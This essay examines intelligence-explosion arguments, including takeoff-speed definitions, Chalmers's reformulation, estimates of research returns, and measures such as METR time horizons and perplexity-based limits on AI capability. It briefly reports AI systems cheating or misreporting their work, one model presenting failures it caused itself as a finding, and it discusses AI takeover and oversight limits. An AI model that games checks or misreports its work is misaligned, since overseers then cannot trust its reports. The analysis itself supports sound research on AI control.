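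Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He added that the delay was less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. That is about five years, which is short compared with the field's history but very long compared with a takeoff that lasts hours.

### Takeoff in years and dollars

Bostrom classifies takeoffs as slow, moderate or fast by how long they take, but AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a definition based on world output instead of intelligence. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

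Economic output is measured in units from a true zero, so it makes sense to talk about it doubling. Even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary compared with growth of 3 per cent a year, at which the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one because someone will probably work out how to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the powerful one, and the worse version would already make the economy grow almost as fast.

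*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how sudden a slow takeoff could feel. If AI can replace human labour perfectly, its output triples every year and human output stays at 100, AI output might be 1 in the first year, then 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300. Total output goes from 101 to 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. The last step is the first one-year doubling. Total output almost doubled over the previous four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet hardly anyone looking at economic statistics would have noticed much in the first two of those years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing only an eighth as much as people, and no four-year doubling would come before it.

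When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the definition in 2021, Yudkowsky was willing to predict that no such four-year doubling would happen first. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He and Christiano could disagree this sharply without defining intelligence.

But he thought output was a bad measure of what AI can do. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds almost nothing to output if most of the delay comes from trials and approval. A system that could put perfect self-driving cars on the road would still need permission. Powerful AI might therefore exist for some time without affecting output statistics.

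Progress can also be hard to see in prices. If AI made half the goods in a shopping basket ten times cheaper and didn't change the price of the rest, the basket would cost 55 per cent of its old price. If it made them 10,000 times cheaper, the basket would still cost about 50 per cent. A measure of output based on that basket would barely distinguish the two cases.

Yudkowsky also objected to Christiano's remark that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. In a slow takeoff, the large impact comes a longer time before superintelligence arrives. But people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the large impact also comes later when measured from 2021. Two takeoff curves can look quite different depending on which event the person drawing them uses to line them up, even if both axes have proper units.

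The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor shows how much the two speeds could differ. In a reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 new ones, almost none are left after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. A rise of 0.2 per cent in the multiplication factor therefore turns decline into rapid growth. Graphs of the factor and of the number of neutrons would look very different, but both would be right because these, unlike the three exam scores, are different physical quantities.

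## The explosion argument without the word "intelligence"

Yudkowsky could explain his reactor without using any disputed words. If someone can explain an intelligence explosion the same way, the complaint that "intelligence" has no clear meaning is much weaker.

### Playing Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player might have to get a partner to say "baseball" without using "sport", "bat", "hit" or other obvious words. In the e-book chapter *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, Luke Muehlhauser adapts this into a rule for arguments about AI. If two people mean different things by a word, they should both stop using it and say what they mean.

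His example is the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert says it does, because by "sound" he means vibrations in the air, while Barry says it doesn't, because he means an experience in somebody's head. They no longer disagree once they stop using the word "sound".

Muehlhauser then tried the rule on "intelligence". He started with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is the common core of the definitions Legg and Hutter had surveyed. But if Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more goals without being any smarter. He therefore divided the ability by the resources used, and arrived at his working definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization".

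This makes clear what Muehlhauser means, but some of the old problems remain. Someone still has to choose the domains, weight them, and pick a unit of resources to divide by. A data centre that solves a problem in a minute may be more efficient than a person who solves it in a week if the unit is time, but less efficient if the unit is energy.

A harder test is to replace the word "intelligence" with something specific throughout a whole argument, then check whether we still have reason to believe every step. The argument for an intelligence explosion does better on this test than the argument from exam scores to control of the world, which failed it.

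### Chalmers's G and H

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in a section of his paper titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaced intelligence with specific cognitive capacities, G and H, that we can compare between systems.

1. G is self-amplifying, which means that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. We can create systems with more G than we have.
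3. H is a capacity that we care about, and large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H.
4. So, unless something prevents it, G will explode and H will explode with it.

In Good's version, G and H are both intelligence. Chalmers suggested programming ability for G and some specific kind of reasoning for H. AI companies are now trying to automate their own research, so a natural choice is skill at AI research for G and skill at developing other technologies, such as medicines and batteries, for H.

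Suppose that we can score skill at AI research, that human researchers score 100, and that the best system they can build scores 110, so it is 10 per cent better than they are. If G is self-amplifying, this system can build one that is at least 10 per cent better than the best that humans can build, and so scores at least 121. That system can build one that scores at least 133, and so on.

H doesn't have to grow as fast as G. Suppose getting better at developing other technologies is harder, so that a hundredfold improvement takes a thousandfold increase in G. The process then needs 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold increase in G alone.

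Chalmers also states the conditions exactly. Let G(x) be a system's score, and let G′(x) be the highest score of any system that x could create. G "strictly tracks" G′ if, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b),

G′(a) ÷ G′(b) ≥ G(a) ÷ G(b)

The condition on H is much weaker. For any level of H, there must be some level of G that guarantees a higher one. H can rise as slowly as you like, as long as it has no upper limit.

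These conditions need to hold for only one type of system that we can build and that can build more of its own type, not for every possible mind. They need to hold only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond the human level.

The argument is valid without the word "intelligence". It does require a ratio scale for G, as does any claim about proportionate gains. It also gives no dates, and somebody has to use the abilities it describes. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to build the next system.

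### What is it that explodes?

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, Legg's co-author, agreed with most of Chalmers's paper. But in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he wrote that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence, and so can't tell us what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would look like.

Hutter asked who would notice the explosion in a virtual world full of fast, brilliant programs. The programs would have good reason to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks the same as random noise, so outside observers might see only noise. The programs might not notice either, if everything around them sped up at the same rate as they did. Hutter wondered whether an explosion that nobody experienced would have happened at all.

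In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers thought both groups would probably notice. Even an explosion inside a computer would probably affect the world outside. The inhabitants could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up, and better algorithms would change what they could do as well as how fast they did it.

Choosing a particular H answers much of Hutter's question. If H is skill at developing medicines, patients can find out whether the medicines work without understanding the machines that designed them. But Hutter is right that G and H are unspecified, and we can't predict anything from the argument until somebody specifies them. An explosion in chip design would be very different from one in political persuasion, and evidence for one might not be evidence for the other.

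The philosopher Daniel Dennett also worried that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be too centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously.

Thorstad lists the psychiatrist Chris Nunn and the philosopher Jesse Prinz among those who doubt that general intelligence is a coherent concept. Chalmers's 2012 reply addressed other parts of their commentaries. Nunn had stressed the role of culture and argued that intelligence is more than information-processing. Chalmers replied that engineers could surround an AI with other intelligent systems, and that he had not equated intelligence with information-processing in his argument. Someone who prefers to talk about understanding can substitute that word throughout.

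Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that the argument proves "both too much and too little". If it worked, he thought, a singularity would probably have happened already, and we would be living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who would probably destroy us before we became a threat to them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run most of their simulations without watching them, and so would have little to fear from us. This exchange isn't about the meaning of "intelligence". The best answer to Nunn and Prinz on general intelligence is the argument with G and H, which doesn't use the concept.

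### Do other technologies follow?

Good AI researchers would probably make decent chemists if they had studied chemistry instead. We can't assume the same of a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, and Chalmers himself called it an open question how much one capacity would increase with another.

But he noticed that the premise is easier to satisfy if systems that are good at AI research don't have to be good at chemistry themselves, as long as they get better at building systems that are. This would help even in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where each ability needs separate work, because automated researchers could do that work.

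They would still need something for the chemistry system to learn from. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models making their own attempts and quickly learning which ones succeeded. AI research allows this too, because an AI agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. Progress in biology may depend more on experiments that are slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

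Chan and colleagues therefore think that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general. The premise about H may be true of some technologies and false of others, so we have to check each one separately.

Skill at developing a technology is also different from having the technology. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

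### Turing and the average human

The argument depends mostly on the premise that G is self-amplifying. In the original argument, this premise was that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

As brief evidence, he wrote that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that Turing's ability led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important.

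Thorstad replied that this confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they were much worse at designing computers. So the example doesn't show that more intelligence brings proportionately more design ability.

Chalmers could avoid the confusion by talking only about design ability, but Thorstad argues that the example would still fail. Turing's machines may not have been able to design anything. It also isn't clear that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, since designing a computer is good evidence that he was much better. The example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas hadn't been used up. Even if a small lead made a huge difference then, it might not after many rounds of improvement.

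Thorstad is right about Turing, and his criticism shows what the Taboo test can do. Once we ask which ability each half of the comparison is about, the evidence no longer supports the thesis, though the thesis could still be true.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences challenged it in another way. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of those activities, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion.

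Nobody expects a teaching explosion, although the argument for one has the same form as Good's. We can say why without defining "teaching". A teacher who is 10 per cent better than another probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the human brain limits how far the process can go. Chalmers thought a defender of the original argument could say that designing AI is different in these respects. It may well be, since engineers can redesign a machine in ways that teachers can't redesign a brain, but the claim needs evidence.

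Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. A 10 per cent improvement might lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if the series never ended, the total improvement would be only about 21 per cent. In his 2012 reply, he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that his argument largely depended on it.

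### How hard is it to improve?

Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* tries to make this question easier by splitting it up. It starts from Bostrom's equation, which divides design effort by recalcitrance, and proposes studying how hard it is to improve at each task involved in self-improvement.

If a system's own contribution to the design effort grows in proportion to its ability and recalcitrance stays constant, its ability grows exponentially. Benthall points out that the result is very different if recalcitrance also grows with ability. Suppose a system at level *I* supplies *I* units of effort a year, its human engineers supply another 10, and raising its level by one takes *I* + 20 units. Its yearly gain is (*I* + 10)/(*I* + 20), which is two-thirds of a level at level 10 and 0.99 at level 980. The gain always stays below one level a year, even though the system keeps helping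 to improve itself.

Benthall's worked case is prediction, which is useful for almost any goal. He treats a predictor as a system that starts with some beliefs about how likely various hypotheses are and updates them when it gets data. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but never more than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
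- It can start from better beliefs, but it has no intelligent way of choosing them without evidence.
- It can get better data, but for that it has to deal with the outside world.

Benthall concludes that a system can't easily become much better at prediction just by rewriting itself, and that an explosion is therefore unlikely.

This is a useful way to break up the problem, but the conclusion is too strong. A limit on speed constrains only a system close to it. A program that runs a thousand times slower than its hardware allows can still double its speed almost ten times. We need to know how much room for improvement is left and how quickly improvements get harder to make, and we can't learn either from the fact that a limit exists.

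### The returns to research

Economists and AI researchers have tried to measure how quickly the work gets harder. They replace G with software efficiency, the performance a developer can get from a given amount of computing power. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, software efficiency has doubled.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of these automated researchers, which then work on the next improvement. But the next improvement may be harder to find.

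The returns parameter, *r*, compares these two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research ever done on AI software makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is ½, the total must quadruple for efficiency to double.

In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, twice as many researchers do twice as much work, and nothing else limits them. If the next doubling needs four times as much work as the last, it takes twice as long. If it needs less than twice as much work, it takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If it needs exactly twice as much work, it takes the same time, which is the case where *r* = 1.

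| *r* | Work needed for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times |

This is very close to Chalmers's question about whether G brings proportionately more ability to create G, but it has two advantages. People can measure efficiency and count researchers, so doubling either has a definite meaning. This version also allows for an explosion despite diminishing returns, because *r* can be above 1 even when each improvement is harder to find than the last.

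Most published estimates are above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses about 1.25, which Erdil and colleagues found in 2024 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

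Values of *r* within this range imply very different rates of acceleration. In the simplest model, the eleventh doubling of efficiency takes about a third as long as the first if *r* is 1.2, but only about 4 per cent as long if *r* is 1.9.

Even an exact value of *r* wouldn't determine how fast progress accelerates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, writes *r* as λ/β, where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress and β measures how much progress slows down as the software gets better. *GATE* starts from the estimate of 1.25 for *r* and a λ of 0.4, which imply a β of 0.32. With those numbers, doubling the workforce makes efficiency grow only about 32 per cent faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other, while doubling efficiency makes it grow about 20 per cent slower. If research is fully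 automated, both happen together, so the growth rate rises by only about 6 per cent with each doubling. In the simplest model, the same *r* would raise it by about 15 per cent.

Thorstad's complaint about Turing applies here too, but less strongly, because these estimates rest on far more than one example. Still, they come from a period when people did the research and most fields had not run out of good ideas. Acceleration lasts only while *r* stays above 1. The DeepMind paper concludes that the returns may be high enough for explosive growth but that the evidence is inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

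### Bottlenecks

A high value of *r* doesn't guarantee an explosion, because research needs inputs besides researchers, such as computing power for experiments. A company with a fixed number of chips could use better software to run a hundred times as many automated researchers, but not a hundred times as many large experiments.

Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, better software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It might if small experiments are good enough. Researchers can predict some results for large models from very small ones, but some methods work at a small scale and fail at a large one. A company could test whether small experiments are good enough by using them to choose methods and checking whether the same methods perform best at full scale.

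Training also takes time. The largest training runs can last three months or more, so a company that trained each system from scratch, one after another, could produce at most about four generations a year, however capable its researchers were. It could avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding ways to train faster, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

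Tasks that only people can do would be another bottleneck. Anthropic reported that AI systems did 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go about 35 per cent faster. If AI did 99 per cent instantly, it would go 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest.

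Other evidence also points to rapid but incomplete automation. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, compared with seconds in 2023. In some situations they are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and AI systems sometimes cheat or misreport what they have done.

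These figures are relevant to Chalmers's premise that we can create systems with more G than we have. They show that we have already done this for parts of AI research, but not yet for AI research as a whole. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far are too small to start an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the necessary level.

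### From meaning to fact

Critics can keep their other objections when "intelligence" is removed from the argument. Thorstad can still argue that *r* will fall below 1 as good ideas run out, and Benthall can argue that data will be the bottleneck. Someone who thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence can accept or reject each premise about AI research, because none of them contains that concept.

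Dropping the word "intelligence" changes the kind of evidence that could settle the matter. No experiment could have settled Albert and Barry's dispute about sound, but Chan and colleagues can name the figures they need for a better estimate of *r*. They want to know how AI companies divide their research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing to run automated researchers. Only the companies have most of this information, which makes the question hard for outsiders to answer but not meaningless.

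This change narrows the conclusion. If we accept all the premises, with AI research as G and other technologies as H, we can conclude that machines will become enormously better at developing technology. We can't conclude that they will be wise, good at politics, or better than us at everything. To reach the machine at the top of Urban's staircase, someone would have to argue separately that each of the other abilities in the story can also serve as H.

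## Definitions and measures that make the claim testable

Nobody can test Chalmers's argument until somebody says how to measure G and H. This step, called operationalisation, replaces a loose concept with a stated procedure for measuring or checking it. For example, a doctor operationalises fever by checking whether a thermometer under the tongue reads above 38°C, rather than judging whether the patient seems feverish.

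### What the tests test

The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea its most radical form in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), which held that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. Physicists had talked for centuries about distant events happening at the same time without saying how anyone could check. Einstein then showed that whether two such events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman wanted to keep physics from being caught out like that again.

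Taken literally, Bridgman's doctrine makes "length" two concepts, because we measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the Moon by timing reflected light. Bridgman accepted this. Worse, the doctrine implies that no measure could ever be wrong. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring had written that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. He meant it as a starting point for research, but as a final definition it would protect any test from criticism. If someone published an intelligence test that measured people's feet, we couldn't object that the results, though exact to the millimetre, had nothing to do with intelligence.

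The foot test lacks construct validity, a psychological term that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained in 1955. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the property it is meant to measure. Nobody has a perfect measure of intelligence to check a new test against, so researchers look for indirect signs. Scores should track those from other tests of the same property but not those from unrelated tests, and they should predict what the property ought to predict. A reading test lacks construct validity if pupils can answer the questions without reading the passage, even if each pupil gets the same mark every time.

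### Definitions for any possible mind

Legg and Hutter tried to escape human bias by testing an agent in every environment a computer could simulate. Their measure, universal intelligence (2007), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which could be a person, a program or a thermostat.
- μ is an environment that gives the agent observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward we should expect the agent to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1.
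- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment.
- Σ means adding up the results for all the environments.

Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. The result is one number between 0 and 1.

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated it by testing simple learning programs in randomly generated environments. But they had to choose a language in which to write the environments, which is a deeper problem because the length of a program depends on the language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it.

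Suppose one language needs 3 bits to describe a maze and 6 bits to describe a bargaining game, while another needs 6 bits for the maze and 3 for the game. Agent X earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the game, and agent Y earns 0.2 and 0.9. If these are the only environments, the first language gives the maze a weight of 1/8 and the game 1/64, so X scores 0.114 and Y scores 0.039. The second language swaps the weights, so X scores 0.027 and Y scores 0.116.

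Translating from one such language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but even 30 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a billion. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that a suitable choice of language can put almost any agent near the top or the bottom of the ranking, which makes the ranking entirely subjective in this sense. The formula is exact, but the choice of language determines how it weights abilities, so the old argument over those weights remains.

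Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization", which Muehlhauser adopted, also has a unit. In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky suggested ranking all possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them and finding the fraction at least as good as the one it achieved. The agent's optimization power in bits is the number of times we have to halve the full set of outcomes to reach that fraction. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so solving it achieves about 65 bits.

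That number depends on which outcomes we count. If we include the positions someone could make by taking the cube apart and reassembling it, there are 12 times as many, and the same person making the same turns gets 3.6 more bits. Yudkowsky didn't say how to measure the "efficient" and "cross-domain" parts of the definition. Bits alone don't distinguish someone who worked out how to solve the cube from someone who memorised the method.

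### Learning, and the well-educated adult

The AI researcher François Chollet centered *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) on the difference between having skills and being able to acquire them. A developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so he thought skill was a poor sign of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. A system scores higher if the tasks differ greatly from those it has encountered before, and lower if it started with a lot of relevant knowledge or needed many examples.

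His full formula uses program lengths, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. In practice, researchers use his puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The score is usually the percentage of puzzles solved.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 per cent of a hidden set of Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computing power. A graph of these percentages would appear to show the system getting smarter, although it had only used more computing power. The graph would leave out efficiency, which Chollet had set out to measure. Even a score that accounted for computing power would only cover these puzzles.

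*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, starts from human psychology instead. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reading and writing, mathematics, vision, speed and several kinds of memory, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent.

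The individual scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues added the scores, so high scores elsewhere offset the zero. The harmonic mean of the same ten scores would be zero. How the scores are combined therefore affects whether GPT-5 appears to be more than halfway to AGI or to be missing something essential.

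The scale also ends at 100 per cent, the level of the educated adult. GPT-5 got the maximum mark for mathematics in 2025, so a later model couldn't score higher, even though it began producing groundbreaking results on open problems, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This definition could help to date the start of a takeoff, but it can't measure progress after that.

### Hours of human work

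METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures AI ability in a unit with no upper limit. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. They timed experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises, and found the time at which that chance is 50 per cent.

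A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work. The model may finish or fail in five minutes. It would also fail half of these tasks, so no one could rely on it for two-hour jobs. In the original study, the horizon for 80 per cent success was about a fifth as long as the one for 50 per cent.

METR first found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In 2026 it revised the test by adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, estimated that the horizon was now growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months.

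The estimates are much less certain than a smooth curve suggests. In April 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI discussed an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than two years of progress at the old rate and over a year at the new one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One difficulty is cost, since timing a single expert on a 200-hour task takes five weeks of paid work.

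A bigger worry is construct validity, because test tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, while real work often has neither. The writer Ramez Naam criticised extrapolations of the horizon on these grounds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), which compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He reports that, at 80 per cent success, the horizon on OpenAI's own real work grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

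This shows that "can do tasks that take an expert a week" is still ambiguous until somebody says whose tasks they are, not that METR measured its own tasks badly. Both versions can be tested, though, and Naam could make his criticism of the forecasts only because they were stated in hours.

### One number from many exams

Ordinary benchmarks stop measuring progress once models approach the highest possible score. Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9, GPT-4 86.4 and GPT-4.1 90.2. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. A graph of MMLU scores shows progress stopping around 2024 only because models had few valid questions left to get right.

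The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining benchmarks. The method notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explain that it uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. The method gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*. A model's predicted score follows an S-shaped curve in *C* − *D*, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half marks. A computer then looks for the values of *C* and *D* that best fit all the published scores.

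Two models can therefore be compared even if they didn't take all the same exams. If the first took exams A and B, and the second took B and C, their results on B link A and C. As with chess ratings, only the gaps between scores are meaningful.

Combining so many benchmarks into one score hides the differences between them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. Someone who cares about automated programming would rank Fable above Astra, the reverse of their order in the index.

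### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI also tests models on the work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. People grade the output against a list of what an employee would have to get right. A score of 100 per cent means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models this way in November, and none met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index.

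One possible cause of such a gap is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models did worse on open-ended tasks in an earlier round. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark with one right answer per question would rarely reveal this kind of mistake.

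Chance may also play a part, because Epoch has far fewer work tasks than the benchmarks have questions. That earlier round had only five categories of task, so a 17-point gap in the average could come entirely from one category in which the models were 85 points apart.

Hong and colleagues note that a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since models may have met the easier requirements first. A manager would reject or send back work at that level. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. This keeps the test informative but hides progress. If five categories average 65 per cent, adding a sixth with a score of 100 would raise the average to 71.

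The index and the work test measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The index is better for tracking progress over many years because it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The work test is better evidence about whether AI can replace a researcher, which is closer to what Chalmers's G requires.

### A limit measured in perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* included a measure of this kind in a proposal for controlling AI. It called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposed basing those limits on perplexity, which it called "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, wrote the proposal.

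Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as an even guess between two tokens.

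Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it earlier that month in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, and GPT-4 had one of about 0.91. Below 0.8, models developed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and Pachocki expects more surprises at about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers can measure perplexity before they train a model for particular tasks, and it keeps falling after ordinary benchmarks have saturated. He proposed that companies agree not to cross certain limits until they can monitor their models well enough.

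These numbers are exact, but it is hard to say what they show about intelligence, because nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reproduces a comment in which Yudkowsky makes this point, and Pachocki agrees that he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. A limit at 0.70 would be precise, but nobody could say what it would prevent.

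The scale also has no useful human reference point. The proposal is about how far AI may exceed people, but people are very bad at predicting the next token. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models do it better than people. On a graph of perplexity, AI would have passed the human line years before anyone thought it was as intelligent as a person.

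Even a measured improvement is hard to interpret. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows where the floor is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 per cent of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only 13 per cent if it is 0.3. Pachocki lists this uncertainty as a weakness, and expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

### Kaplan's reply

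In response, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A detailed account in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the numbers behind them.

One drawback is that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

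| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but very different scores. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan is judging one imperfect measure by another, which his own company runs. But Pachocki had already conceded the main point when he listed, among the weaknesses of perplexity, that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases capabilities without lowering perplexity.

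Another drawback is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Companies normally want their test scores to look good, but under a limit they would want their loss to look bad. They could easily do this by changing how they finish the first stage of training or by adding a second objective to it. The finished product would be just as good, and customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering an index score is harder, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

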